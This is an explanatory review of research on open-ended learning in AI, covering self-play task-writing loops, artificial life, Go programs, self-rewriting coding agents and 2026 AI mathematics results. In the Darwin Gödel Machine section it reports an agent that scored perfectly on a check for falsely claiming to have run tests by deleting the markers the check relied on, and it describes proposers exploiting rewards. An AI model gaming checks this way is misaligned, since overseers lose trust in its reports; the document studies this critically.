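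Sakana AI's summary, also titled *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), concludes that people are better than the agents at recognizing when a lucky accident is worth pursuing, refining it, and then making a larger leap. The company, where several of the researchers work, says it doesn't yet know what the agents are missing. Newer models don't necessarily do better. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushroom shapes.

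The agents' instructions may also have contributed. They set the goal of evolving images that resemble "familiar real-world objects", while the original site gave its users no such goal. This gives an agent a reason to keep refining an image of a can that already looks like a can. The researchers also had to set a fixed session length, because agents that could publish whenever they liked released one near-duplicate after another.

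### Judging a task by what it leads to

A system could judge a task by whether learning it helps with later tasks, which doesn't require deciding whether the task is interesting. Suppose three copies of an agent get an hour each to learn 20 unfamiliar mazes. The copy that first practised the ring maze learns 12 of them. The copy that first practised turning 37 times learns 3, the same as the copy that practised neither. Practising the ring maze therefore helped the agent learn nine more mazes, while practising the turns made no difference.

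But somebody had to choose the 20 mazes. If the test had consisted of turning 38 times, 39 times and so on, practice at turning would have looked very useful. Testing every candidate task this way would also take an enormous amount of computation, so a system would still need a way to guess, with little computation, which tasks are promising.

Taste may be such a guess. Zhang and colleagues justify human interest partly on these grounds, since children at play and scientists in a new field often learn skills that only become useful much later. Their Crafter experiment can't separate interest from later usefulness, because the interesting tasks were also steps towards harder ones. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* explicitly treats interest as a forecast of how much better a learner will become at compressing what it observes.

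A task's usefulness may become clear only in retrospect. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) took six images that Picbreeder users had found and tried to evolve them again with the same kind of network. Their automated search rewarded resemblance to the target image. Users had reached a skull in 74 generations, through images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The automated search failed to reach it in any of 20 runs of 30,000 generations, with ten times as many images per generation. It also never reached a butterfly, and it reached an eye once.

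The comparison is somewhat unfair, because users found the skull only once and might not find it again either. Still, it shows that resemblance to a goal can be a poor guide to the steps that lead there. A system that judged the crescent by its usefulness for making skulls would have had no reason to keep it.

Picbreeder's ratings give some idea of how well taste predicts usefulness. Top-rated images had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, compared with 0.09 for all images. However, about four times as many users branched from the top-rated images, which the front page displayed prominently, so the extra attention could explain the whole difference. The figures also imply that only about 37 percent of top-rated images had a top-rated parent. If the site had kept only top-rated images for breeding, it would have lost the images from which most top-rated ones were bred.

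## Do language models that write their own tasks keep improving?

In most published experiments, language models that write their own tasks improve for a few rounds and then stall or get worse. The experiments all use some version of the same loop. A language model (the proposer) writes a task, the same model or a second copy of it (the solver) attempts the task several times, and a verifier marks the attempts. The solver then trains on the marked answers, and the proposer trains to write tasks that suit the solver's current level. As the solver improves, the proposer stops earning rewards for tasks that have become too easy, so it has to find harder ones. The loop has no built-in end because people supply neither the tasks nor the answers.

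### Two rewards for the proposer

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, base the proposer's reward *r* on the solver's success rate *p* over several attempts:

*r* = 1 − *p*, except that *r* = 0 if *p* = 0 or *p* = 1.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use

*r* = 1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|,

and subtract a penalty if the task resembles others in the same batch. Without the penalty, the rewards are:

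| Success rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas are frontier criteria. They give no reward for a task that the current solver always or never gets right, and the reward for a given task changes as the solver learns. They differ in which difficulty they reward most: R-Zero favors tasks the solver gets right half the time, while Absolute Zero favors tasks it rarely gets right, as does the regret measure that Faro and colleagues used for puzzles. As with that measure, hard tasks receive less reward in practice than the formula suggests. With eight attempts, a task with a true success rate of 0.1 receives an average reward of 0.47 under Absolute Zero instead of 0.9.

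In R-Zero, *p* measures how often the solver's answers agree rather than how often they are right, because the system has no answer key. The solver answers each question ten times, the most common answer counts as correct, and *p* is the share of answers that match it. Ten different answers therefore give *p* = 0.1. If the solver gives the same wrong answer five times, *p* is 0.5 and the question gets the maximum reward.

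### Absolute Zero

In Absolute Zero, one model both proposes and solves tasks about short Python programs. The solver has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of input-output examples. A Python interpreter first runs each proposed program and rejects it if it crashes, uses risky packages or gives different outputs on two runs. This run also supplies the correct answer, so the proposer doesn't have to know it. The loop started with a single program that returns its input unchanged.

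They tried it on several models, mostly base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Scores are averages over standard coding and mathematics tests, and "B" stands for billions of parameters.

| Starting model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 |

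Absolute Zero's 7B coding model beat the best comparison model, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated problems, by 1.8 points. But the comparison model had started from the general version of Qwen2.5. When Absolute Zero started from that version too, it scored 46.8, which was 1.8 points below the comparison model.

Absolute Zero trains continuously instead of in rounds. On tests that resembled the training tasks, the 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the 3B model seemed to level off. The runs don't show when the larger models would have stopped improving.

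The frontier reward contributed surprisingly little. When Zhao and colleagues left the proposer untrained, so the reward couldn't affect it, the general 7B model scored 45.4 instead of 46.8. The score fell to 43.8 when they stopped showing the proposer earlier tasks and stopped asking it for something different.

### R-Zero

R-Zero uses two copies of a base model, a Challenger and a Solver, and focuses on mathematics. In each round, the Challenger trains for five steps and then writes 8,000 questions. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the system keeps the questions on which three to seven of those answers agree. The Solver then trains on these questions for 15 steps, with the most common answer as the label. *Self-Questioning Language Models* describes a similar loop that starts from a single prompt naming a topic, such as algebra word problems.

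Huang and colleagues followed three sizes of Qwen3 for four rounds and measured average scores on mathematics tests:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

All three models made most of their gains in the first round. The larger models kept their gains longer, but none was at its best in round 4. An 8B version rose from 48.6 to 53.6 in three rounds, and two models derived from Llama gained 2 to 3 points. These are real gains, since the 4B model's peak matched its score after training on human-labelled problems alone. Training the Challenger raised the 4B model's score by about 5 points, but raised the scores of the other three models in that comparison by less than 2 points each.

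The questions got harder, though perhaps not by much. The Solver from round 1 correctly answered 59 percent of a sample of round-1 questions and 47 percent of a sample from round 3. Part of this drop may be because it had trained on round-1 questions. The original model, which had not trained on any of these questions, scored 48 percent on round 1, 52.5 percent on round 2 and 44 percent on round 3.

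### Rewarding the student's progress

A success rate is only a proxy for the solver's improvement, which is what the proposer should aim for. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) measured the improvement itself in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*. They collected competition problems that Llama 3.2 3B had failed to solve in any of 128 attempts, so training on them directly achieves little.

In SOAR, one copy of the model, the teacher, writes sets of easier problems with answers. Another copy, the student, trains on a set for ten steps. The teacher never sees the hard problems, but its reward is the change in the student's accuracy on a sample of them. The student then returns to its earlier state, but if the teacher's average reward over three steps exceeds one percentage point, the best student becomes the new starting point.

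Students that trained only on hard problems from the MATH collection solved 9.6 percent of unseen hard ones within 32 attempts. Adding the problem sets that had led to promotions raised this by 9.3 percentage points. On a second collection, HARP, the gain was 4.2 points. Sundaram and colleagues also trained teachers in the usual way, by rewarding them for problems of moderate difficulty. These teachers' problems helped less, and one of three such teachers wrote problems that led to little or no progress.

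This is good evidence that measured progress is a better reward than a middling success rate. However, the reward depends on a fixed set of problems that people wrote and answered, so it would stop guiding the teacher once the student had solved them. The runs ended well before that point, when no student had earned more than four promotions in up to 200 teacher steps and the teachers' rewards had levelled off.

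### Why the loops stall

The simplest explanation for R-Zero's decline is that the Solver trains on wrong answers. Huang and colleagues took GPT-4o's answers as correct and found that 79 percent of the labels were right in round 1, 69 percent in round 2 and 63 percent in round 3. The frontier criterion contributes to this because it selects questions on which the Solver's answers disagree, where a majority vote is least reliable. When a single model both wrote and answered the questions, the labels were less accurate and its score peaked in round 1.

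But wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. In another check, where Gemini marked the labels, the 0.6B model began to decline after a round in which 71 percent of its labels were right, while the 4B model kept improving until only 49 percent were. In SOAR, 33 percent of the problems that led to promotions had fully correct answers. Teachers rewarded for moderate difficulty wrote problems with correct answers 55 percent of the time, yet their students learned less. Absolute Zero largely avoids wrong labels because Python computes the answers, but its smallest model still levelled off.

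The tasks can also become too similar. Sundaram and colleagues estimated how many distinct ideas a set of 128 problems contained. They found about 35 in sets from the untrained teacher, 32 to 35 in sets from teachers rewarded for student progress, and only 11 in sets from teachers rewarded for moderate difficulty. R-Zero's penalty for repetition helps, and removing it lowered the 4B model's score by 3.3 points. However, the penalty compares only the wording of questions within one batch, so a Challenger can avoid it by changing a question's story while requiring the same method, or by repeating questions from the last round.

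*R-Diverse* (2026) calls this a "diversity illusion". Its method encourages variety across rounds and in the skills that questions require. Performance kept improving for five rounds with this method, while R-Zero typically levelled off or declined after three. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also finds that tasks stop varying in function early in a run, and that word-based measures don't detect this. Restricting the words available to the proposer kept the tasks varied and raised the solver's scores by an average of 4.4 points at 8B parameters. Similar convergence occurs without rewards for tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that long conversations between copies of a model drift towards the same states whatever the topic, much like the AI Picbreeder runs that filled up with can lids.

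Another cause is tasks that are hard only because they are obscure. Suppose a proposer writes a program that scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash and returns the last bit. Python can check the answer, and the program gives the same output every time. A model that can't compute the hash without running code will be right about half the time, however long it practises. Absolute Zero would keep giving the proposer a reward of about 0.5 for such tasks, and R-Zero's formula would give about 0.75 on average. The proposer would get the same reward for asking the model to guess a coin flip, but the hash programs pass the check meant to exclude random programs.

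Real proposers seem to drift in this direction. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), most methods reward problems only by the solver's pass rate, and problem quality then degrades until learning levels off. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work that attributes the plateau in long runs to a problem generator that exploits its reward. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* describes proposers that drift towards trivial or unsolvable tasks.

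What the proposer already knows limits the tasks it can write. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a survey, finds that proposers tend to write tidy, familiar tasks close to their original training data and to miss rare but demanding ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors. *Agent0* describes a similar problem in earlier loops and gives its agents external tools. *Dr. Zero* (2026) connects the loop to a search engine. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the Challenger a few human-written examples and also trains the Solver on some, which raised an 8B model's score 3 points above R-Zero's. This suggests that outside material helps, but it doesn't show that the proposer's limited knowledge was the cause, because human examples also add variety and correct answers.

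Training can fail even when people provide the tasks. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a 7B model trained on coding problems from existing collections. Its success rate rose from 25 to 81 percent in about 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. This was a single run, but it suggests that the proposer may not cause every collapse.

### What a closed loop needs

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks how a system that receives nothing from outside could keep improving. An observer judges its performance but can't intervene, so the system must learn from an internal substitute for the observer's judgement, such as a reward function. Schaul answers with the three conditions mentioned earlier, calling them feedback, coverage and scale. Feedback must be informative and stay in line with what the observer wants, because learning can correct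 an agent's behaviour but not the feedback itself. Coverage means that the agent's data must stay broad enough to include everything the observer cares about. Scale means enough memory and computing power.

Schaul regards feedback and coverage as fundamental problems and scale as a temporary one, on the assumption that computing power will keep growing. Wrong labels and obscure tasks are failures of feedback, while repetitive tasks and a proposer's limited knowledge are failures of coverage. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes an experimental study that reached a similar conclusion. The study found that self-play normally collapses if either the selection of training data or the link between reward and reality fails.

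The conditions are more useful for diagnosing a stalled loop than for predicting whether a new one will stall. Coverage, for example, depends on what the observer will test, and the system usually doesn't have that information. After any failure, someone can argue that the coverage was too narrow.

Schaul's example of a loop that could work is a closed system that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, still unproved in 2024. The agent invents lemmas, a proof checker verifies them, and the agent reuses them in later proofs. Schaul admits that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem, because a program can check a proof. For language in general, existing forms of feedback all fall short. Human preferences match what people want but must come from outside the system, and an agent can learn to exploit a model trained to imitate those preferences.

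Schaul's remedy is to have agents play many narrow "language games", each with its own rules and a reliable score. The system would then only have to judge which games are worth playing, which it could do after trying them. Absolute Zero's three kinds of task are a small version of this. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the task of predicting outputs, the 7B model's score fell from 46.8 to 43.3, so having several games helped. But the researchers chose all three kinds of task, and all were about Python.

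### A fixed vocabulary and a fixed verifier

Cao and Yang want AI that can invent, and they describe two gaps that more variety of this kind would not close. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing new basic concepts and keeping them for later use, rather than recombining existing ones. The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging a new concept when its value may become clear only after people or programs have reused it.

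Negative numbers illustrate both gaps. Suppose a loop's tasks and verifier allow only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A solver that answers 3 − 5 with −2 gets no reward, and the proposer gets none for setting the problem, because the success rate is zero. Even if the verifier accepted −2, the reward would be for one correct subtraction, not for the algebra that negative numbers later made simpler.

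Absolute Zero has both limitations to some extent. The interpreter checks whether an output is right, but not whether the program is worth having. Earlier programs serve mainly as examples for the proposer to differ from, and the reward doesn't encourage it to build on useful ones. SOAR narrows the verifier gap by judging problems by what the student can do afterwards. But it measures this over only ten training steps, so an idea that helped only later would get no reward.

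One could object that a fixed vocabulary isn't much of a limit, because Python can express any computation, so Absolute Zero's tasks could in principle contain any concept that a program can represent. In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) argue more generally that a finite set of basic operations and rules for combining them can generate unlimited solutions. They would count a new operation or pattern as interesting if it makes new combinations possible.

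Momennejad and Raileanu are right that a small vocabulary can express endless new things. But the maze generator with a growing number of forks also combines a few parts without limit, and an agent soon has nothing to learn from it. A system still has to find the few combinations worth keeping, which is the verifier gap again. They also want agents to keep discovering reusable operations, so their view is closer to Cao and Yang's than it first seems.

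### New abilities or sharper old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, and training raises this to 80 in 100. The trained model is far more useful, but the original would probably also have solved the problem given several hundred attempts. This matters for open-endedness because a model presumably has a limited number of such unreliable abilities, and a loop that only made them more reliable would eventually stop improving the model.

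R-Zero's results look mostly like sharpening. Each label is one of the Solver's own ten answers, so training can't directly teach it an answer it never gives, although practice on one question may help with others. The 4B model also gained 5.5 of its 6.5 points in the first 15 training steps, which is very little time to learn new mathematics. In Absolute Zero, the 7B coding model's average on mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1 after practice only on Python programs. It may have learned to reason more carefully, but it must already have known most of the mathematics.

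*When Updating Stops Being Learning* suggests that once a model has learned all it can from its own tasks, further training works like self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate itself.

SOAR provides the best evidence against pure sharpening. Its students made progress on problems that the original model had failed 128 times, and their advantage over direct training grew with more attempts. If training only sharpened the model, that advantage should shrink, because extra attempts help a model that rarely succeeds catch up. The teacher's problems added 9.3 points, while giving direct training four times as many attempts per problem added only 2.8.

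However, a model may be able to solve a problem even after failing it 128 times. If it succeeds once in 500 attempts on average, it will fail 128 in a row 77 percent of the time. The original model did solve some of the test problems when the researchers ran it again. Untrained teachers also sometimes wrote problems as useful as those written by trained teachers, and Sundaram and colleagues describe the teacher's training as sharpening. SOAR shows that a model can use its existing knowledge of easier problems to learn to solve harder ones on which direct training makes little progress, but not that it could keep doing so indefinitely.

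*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* proposes testing a loop by fixing a set of hard problems and counting how many it eventually solves. Researchers could first run the original model thousands of times on each problem. If the loop kept solving problems that the original model never solved in those attempts, sharpening would be a much less plausible explanation.

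## Has any artificial system sustained open-ended learning?

No artificial system running by itself has sustained open-ended learning in any published experiment. The self-contained candidates have levelled off or died out, or researchers stopped them too early to settle the question. The strongest candidate is the AI industry of 2026, whose models now solve famous open problems in mathematics, but it qualifies only if we count the laboratories and their staff as part of the learner.

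Researchers usually judge each system by its own measure, which makes the systems hard to compare. Asking the same five questions about each one makes this easier: who supplies the tasks, what counts as new, how long the learning lasted, what stopped it, and how much people intervened. Enhanced POET, for example, generated its own terrain, and its count of newly solved environments was still rising when the run ended after about 12 days. Most language models that wrote their own tasks stalled within a few rounds, and the AI Picbreeder archives accumulated near-duplicates within 2,000 sessions.

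### Tierra, Avida and Geb

The biologist Thomas Ray started Tierra in 1990 with one handwritten program of 80 instructions that only copied itself into free memory. Copying errors produced variants. When the memory filled, the system deleted old and faulty programs to make room. Nobody set any tasks, so a program only had to copy itself before the system deleted it.

Parasites soon appeared. These were programs of 45 instructions that had lost the code for copying and ran their neighbours' code instead. Resistant hosts evolved, followed by programs that exploited the parasites. One self-copying program needed only 22 instructions. The programs created new problems for each other, with no help from Ray after the start. But over runs of hundreds of millions of instructions, almost everything new was a way to copy or to avoid being exploited, and eventually observers stopped seeing new kinds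 of behaviour.

In Avida, which Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began developing in 1993, programs earn extra running time by computing logical functions. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine such functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest function evolved in 23 of 50 populations, each with 3,600 programs. When they rewarded only the hardest function, it evolved in none of 50 populations. The easier functions served as stepping stones, much like the environments POET transferred its agents between. However, the researchers chose the functions, and a population that can compute all nine has no further rewards to discover.

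Geb has no such list. Its agents are controlled by evolving neural networks and move around a grid, fight and reproduce, so the behaviour that works depends on what the other agents do. Geb passes the activity statistics, but its agents' complexity grows only logarithmically with the size of the world and the neural networks, which researchers have to enlarge. Each tenfold enlargement adds about the same amount of complexity as the last.

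Packard and colleagues concluded in 2019 that artificial-life models could not match the open-endedness of biological evolution, and that researchers did not understand its mechanisms well enough to engineer it. The group included Channon, who had built Geb, and Stanley, who had helped to build POET, so it was not hostile to such work. The group also saw progress, particularly on how individuals combine into larger units. In Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry, for instance, a fixed function assigns a fitness to groups of neighbouring entities as well as to single ones, so evolution can move on to ever larger groups.

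The verdict is seven years old, but later work gives little reason to reverse it. *TerraLingua* argues that classical artificial-life systems stall because their worlds have too little structure for innovations to build on each other.

### AlphaGo and self-play

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, improved by playing against itself. Self-play keeps the task suitably difficult at every stage, because a learner that plays a copy of itself wins about half its games, and the copy gets stronger whenever the learner does. People supply the rules of Go and then don't need to intervene.

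A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play in 2017. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. A longer run lasted 40 days and 29 million games, and most of the improvement came early.

Hughes and colleagues treat the successive versions of such a program as its artifacts, and ask how three observers would judge them:

- **An expert** sees moves that a professional would rarely play but that win. Studying earlier versions improves the expert's results, yet the next version still wins. The program is open-ended for the expert.
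- **An average player** finds the program surprising earlier in training, but also stops learning from it earlier, as its style becomes too strange.
- **A perfect player** judges each version by its results against perfect play. No version can do better than the rules allow, so none is ever novel, and the program is not open-ended for this observer at any stage.

The expert's verdict can't hold forever either, because Go has a finite number of positions and improvement must stop at perfect play, if not sooner. Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo open-ended but narrow, because playing Go cannot lead it to science or technology.

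Go programs also had a weakness that self-play had not exposed. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against KataGo, a strong Go program built on similar methods. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games, even when KataGo was playing at a superhuman level. It gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then captures the group. One of the researchers, an amateur player, learned the technique and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games.

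Hughes and colleagues conclude that novelty and learnability do not guarantee that a system explores its whole domain. This also matters for the frontier criterion, because a learner that practises only against itself meets opponents with the same blind spots. Later programs did learn to resist particular versions of the attack, so defending the ring may lie on the learner's capability frontier, but self-play rarely produces the positions it would need to learn this. Retraining did not fully solve the problem, because researchers could train new attackers that beat the improved programs.

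### XLand and AdA

XLand is a simulated 3D world that offers many games instead of one. Software combines landscapes, objects and rules into tasks such as hiding, carrying or finding things. By the end of training in 2021, DeepMind's agents had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. DeepMind trained AdA in the second version, which has 25 billion task variants.

Software, rather than the designers, ordered AdA's tasks, giving priority to those with high estimated learning potential. This makes AdA one of the largest tests of something close to the frontier criterion. Hughes and colleagues take the observer to be a person trying to predict which unfamiliar tasks the agent will be able to do next. The agent kept gaining abilities on tasks it had not practised, in an intelligible order, so the system was both novel and learnable for that person.

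The agent still had untried tasks when the novelty levelled off after about a month, since trying all 25 billion at one per second would take nearly 800 years. Hughes and colleagues thought AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended if given ten times as much computation. Enlarging either the network or the set of tasks let the agent succeed in a wider range of environments. This suggests that the plateau was not a fixed property of the method, although people had to make each enlargement.

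### Programs that rewrite themselves or do research

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues published in 2025, tries to improve the learner instead of the tasks. It starts with a coding agent, a language model together with the program that gives it tools and instructions. At each step the system picks an agent from an archive and has it edit its own program. The new agent then attempts a set of programming problems. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. This minimal criterion preserved some weak agents that later had strong descendants.

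Over 80 steps, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. A run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. Versions that kept only the latest agent instead of an archive did much worse.

The agents invented better ways to edit files and to compare several attempted solutions. These changes improved the learner, but the researchers supplied the benchmarks, and the rules for managing the archive and the language model inside the agents stayed fixed. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the system would eventually need new problems.

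In one experiment the researchers asked for a fix to a different fault, where agents claimed to have run tests when they hadn't. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check used to detect the fault. People noticed because they could inspect the changes. A longer run without inspection might have kept rewarding such tricks.

The AI Scientist uses language models to automate research projects. They propose an idea, search the literature for similar work, write and run the experiments, and write a paper, which another model reviews. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, with the organizers' agreement. One got an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it as planned. *Nature* published an account of the system in 2026.

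The AI Scientist comes closer to setting its own tasks than a system working on a coding benchmark does, and human reviewers provide an outside judgement of novelty. But people chose the research area and picked the three papers from a larger set. Each project ends when its paper is finished, and writing one paper doesn't make the underlying model better at writing the next. According to the *Nature* article, newer language models produced better papers. That improvement came from the companies that trained the models, not from The AI Scientist.

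Sakana AI, which helped develop both systems, presents them as steps towards a goal it has not reached. When it announced a laboratory for self-improving AI in 2026, the company wrote that its systems "must transition from being static tools to autonomous researchers".

### TerraLingua

The agents in TerraLingua can build on texts that earlier agents left, although their language model never changes. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, each with 50 units of energy and a lifespan of at most 100 time steps. They need food to survive, and they can move, trade, steal, reproduce and write. They have no assigned task beyond survival, and people do not intervene during a run.

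The researchers ran eight versions of this world, five times each. A run ended after 3,000 steps or when the population died out. In the main version, runs lasted 1,671 steps on average, or about 17 full lifespans. Small changes to the set-up made a large difference:

- Agents whose instructions urged them to be creative wrote the most, with 9.6 texts each instead of 5.3. But they neglected food and reproduction, and the population died out after 108 steps on average.
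- Agents with plentiful food and a memory of 20 steps lasted only 419 steps. They were also more aggressive than agents in the main version.
- Agents that could write texts but not read them lasted longest, at 2,251 steps. They rarely built on each other's work.

The last result matters for open-endedness because it distinguishes survival from accumulation. In the main version, the longest chain of texts, each drawing on an earlier one, had an average length of 175. One chain began with greetings and proposals to cooperate, then led to a formal procedure for sharing energy and later a master plan. Late in one run, some agents posted commands to report to a central location, and others answered with manifestos for freedom.

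Novelty was much rarer than accumulation. The AI Anthropologist scored each text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with earlier ones, and most texts scored zero. In the main version, only about 0.4 percent scored above 3. Oddly, a note from the first step that read "Hello, I'm alive!" got a 5, presumably because there was almost nothing to compare it with. The percentages cover whole runs, so they don't show whether new ideas were still appearing near the end.

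*TerraLingua* concludes that its world supports open-ended cultural evolution, because new texts persist, form long chains and become more complex. The chains are good evidence of cumulative culture but weak evidence that it would continue, because the runs stopped after at most 30 lifespans and many populations died out well before that. The texts also can't change the physical rules of the world, so agents can't invent farming, though they can write a better guide to finding food.

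### Two claims from 2024

Hughes and colleagues claimed that existing foundation models (large models trained on very broad data) were not open-ended for any observer who could model their training data. They also claimed that improvement from scaling up models trained on passively collected data would soon level off.

They supported the first claim by arguing that if a model can learn the patterns in a fixed collection of data, an observer could learn them too. Nothing the model produced would then be novel to that observer. They conceded that a model might seem open-ended to people, who can't remember everything it knows, but expected its limits to show in narrower fields such as planning.

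Mathematics is a narrower field, and in October 2026 the models' results there astonished experts. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe 372 results that OpenAI released after giving an internal model about 4,000 open problems. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 percent. At least three of the results were important enough to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, so most were not lucky finds of a single exception to a conjecture.

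The model needed little help with each problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

Anthropic reported a similar case the same month in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Many computer scientists had assumed that the worst-case running time must grow exponentially with the number of variables. An internal Claude model disproved this by finding an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly. It found the core of the algorithm on October 16, with 14 million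 tokens of output and no human input. Researchers then helped improve the presentation, and a computer-checked proof confirms the result.

Mathematicians' reactions suggest that such results can be both novel and learnable. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says one result had seemed like "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognized one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems and called the solutions "deeply creative". This is close to Soros's description of being surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect.

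So the first claim no longer describes human observers well, even in a narrow field. Its weak step is assuming that anyone who knows the patterns in the data can foresee what a model will do with them. A proof follows from definitions every expert knows, but finding it may still take millions of tokens. An observer with unlimited computing power might not be surprised by the proof, but people have to watch the search or do it themselves.

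This doesn't make the models open-ended, because Hughes and colleagues require novelty that never runs out, and one large batch of results can't establish that. People had posed the problems, many of them decades ago, and the model solved about 9 percent of the list. Another attempt with the same model might solve more. But if the model's weights stay fixed and nobody extends the list, the model must eventually run out of problems it can solve.

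The second claim is harder to judge. AI progress did not level off, so the paper was wrong if read as a forecast that it would. But Hughes and colleagues were writing about scaling on passive data alone. Since 2024, laboratories have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, often using problems with checkable answers, and on letting models reason for much longer. The paper had recommended reinforcement learning as one of four routes to open-endedness, along with self-improvement, task generation and evolutionary algorithms. The results of 2026 therefore don't show what passive scaling would have achieved without reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. They are at least as consistent with the paper's view that something more was needed as with the opposite view.

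### Who is the learner?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improving AI is. Whether the systems of 2026 count as open-ended learners depends on the answer.

If the learner is a single trained model, solving a problem doesn't normally change its weights. The model that found the 3-SAT algorithm could use its discovery later in the same session, or in another session if someone supplied it, but the discovery did not by itself make the model more capable. By the frontier criterion, the model did something hard without moving its frontier. A single model's training also ends on a fixed date, so most of what people call its progress is the difference between one model and its successor.

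The answer changes if the learner is the laboratory that retrains the models. Each new model can learn from its predecessor's solutions, from new data and from problems its predecessor failed. This sequence has already run for years with no visible plateau. AI also does a growing share of the work. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development. The company uses "leads" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, while people still supervise it.

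Progress at the laboratory may be accelerating. Salvaggio describes an assessment that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that a year's improvement in Anthropic's benchmark scores would have taken two years at the earlier pace, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR described this estimate as very uncertain, and Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence from the published report. Faster benchmark gains count against the idea that the laboratory has reached a plateau, but they don't show that it keeps finding new kinds of things to learn.

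But a laboratory is not an artificial system in the same sense as Tierra, because its staff choose goals, buy computers, design tests and decide which model to release. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, from September 2026, finds that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. It does not find that research has established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. No laboratory has tried running the process without staff for long, so we don't know whether it would continue.

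The third candidate is AI and people together. This combination has the strongest claim to be open-ended, because human culture already was. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. djbinder compares the shock among mathematicians to what Go players felt after AlphaGo, but points out that mathematics is cumulative, since a theorem stays proved and adds to what people understand.

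That difference matters for open-endedness because a new theorem gives people and models something to build on and can suggest questions that nobody could have asked before, while a Go program's victory leaves the game as it was. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's papers, they would use them to do all sorts of new things. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are content to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

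His condition matters because, if people can't absorb results as fast as models produce them, models might keep building on each other's theorems while people are left in the position of the average Go player.

The case for answering yes is therefore that the combined process has kept producing results that experts find new and can learn from, on problems they had been unable to solve for decades, and that AI does more of the work each year. Requiring a learner to work without human help would exclude human scientists too, since none of them works alone. Mathematicians, for example, get most of their problems from other people.

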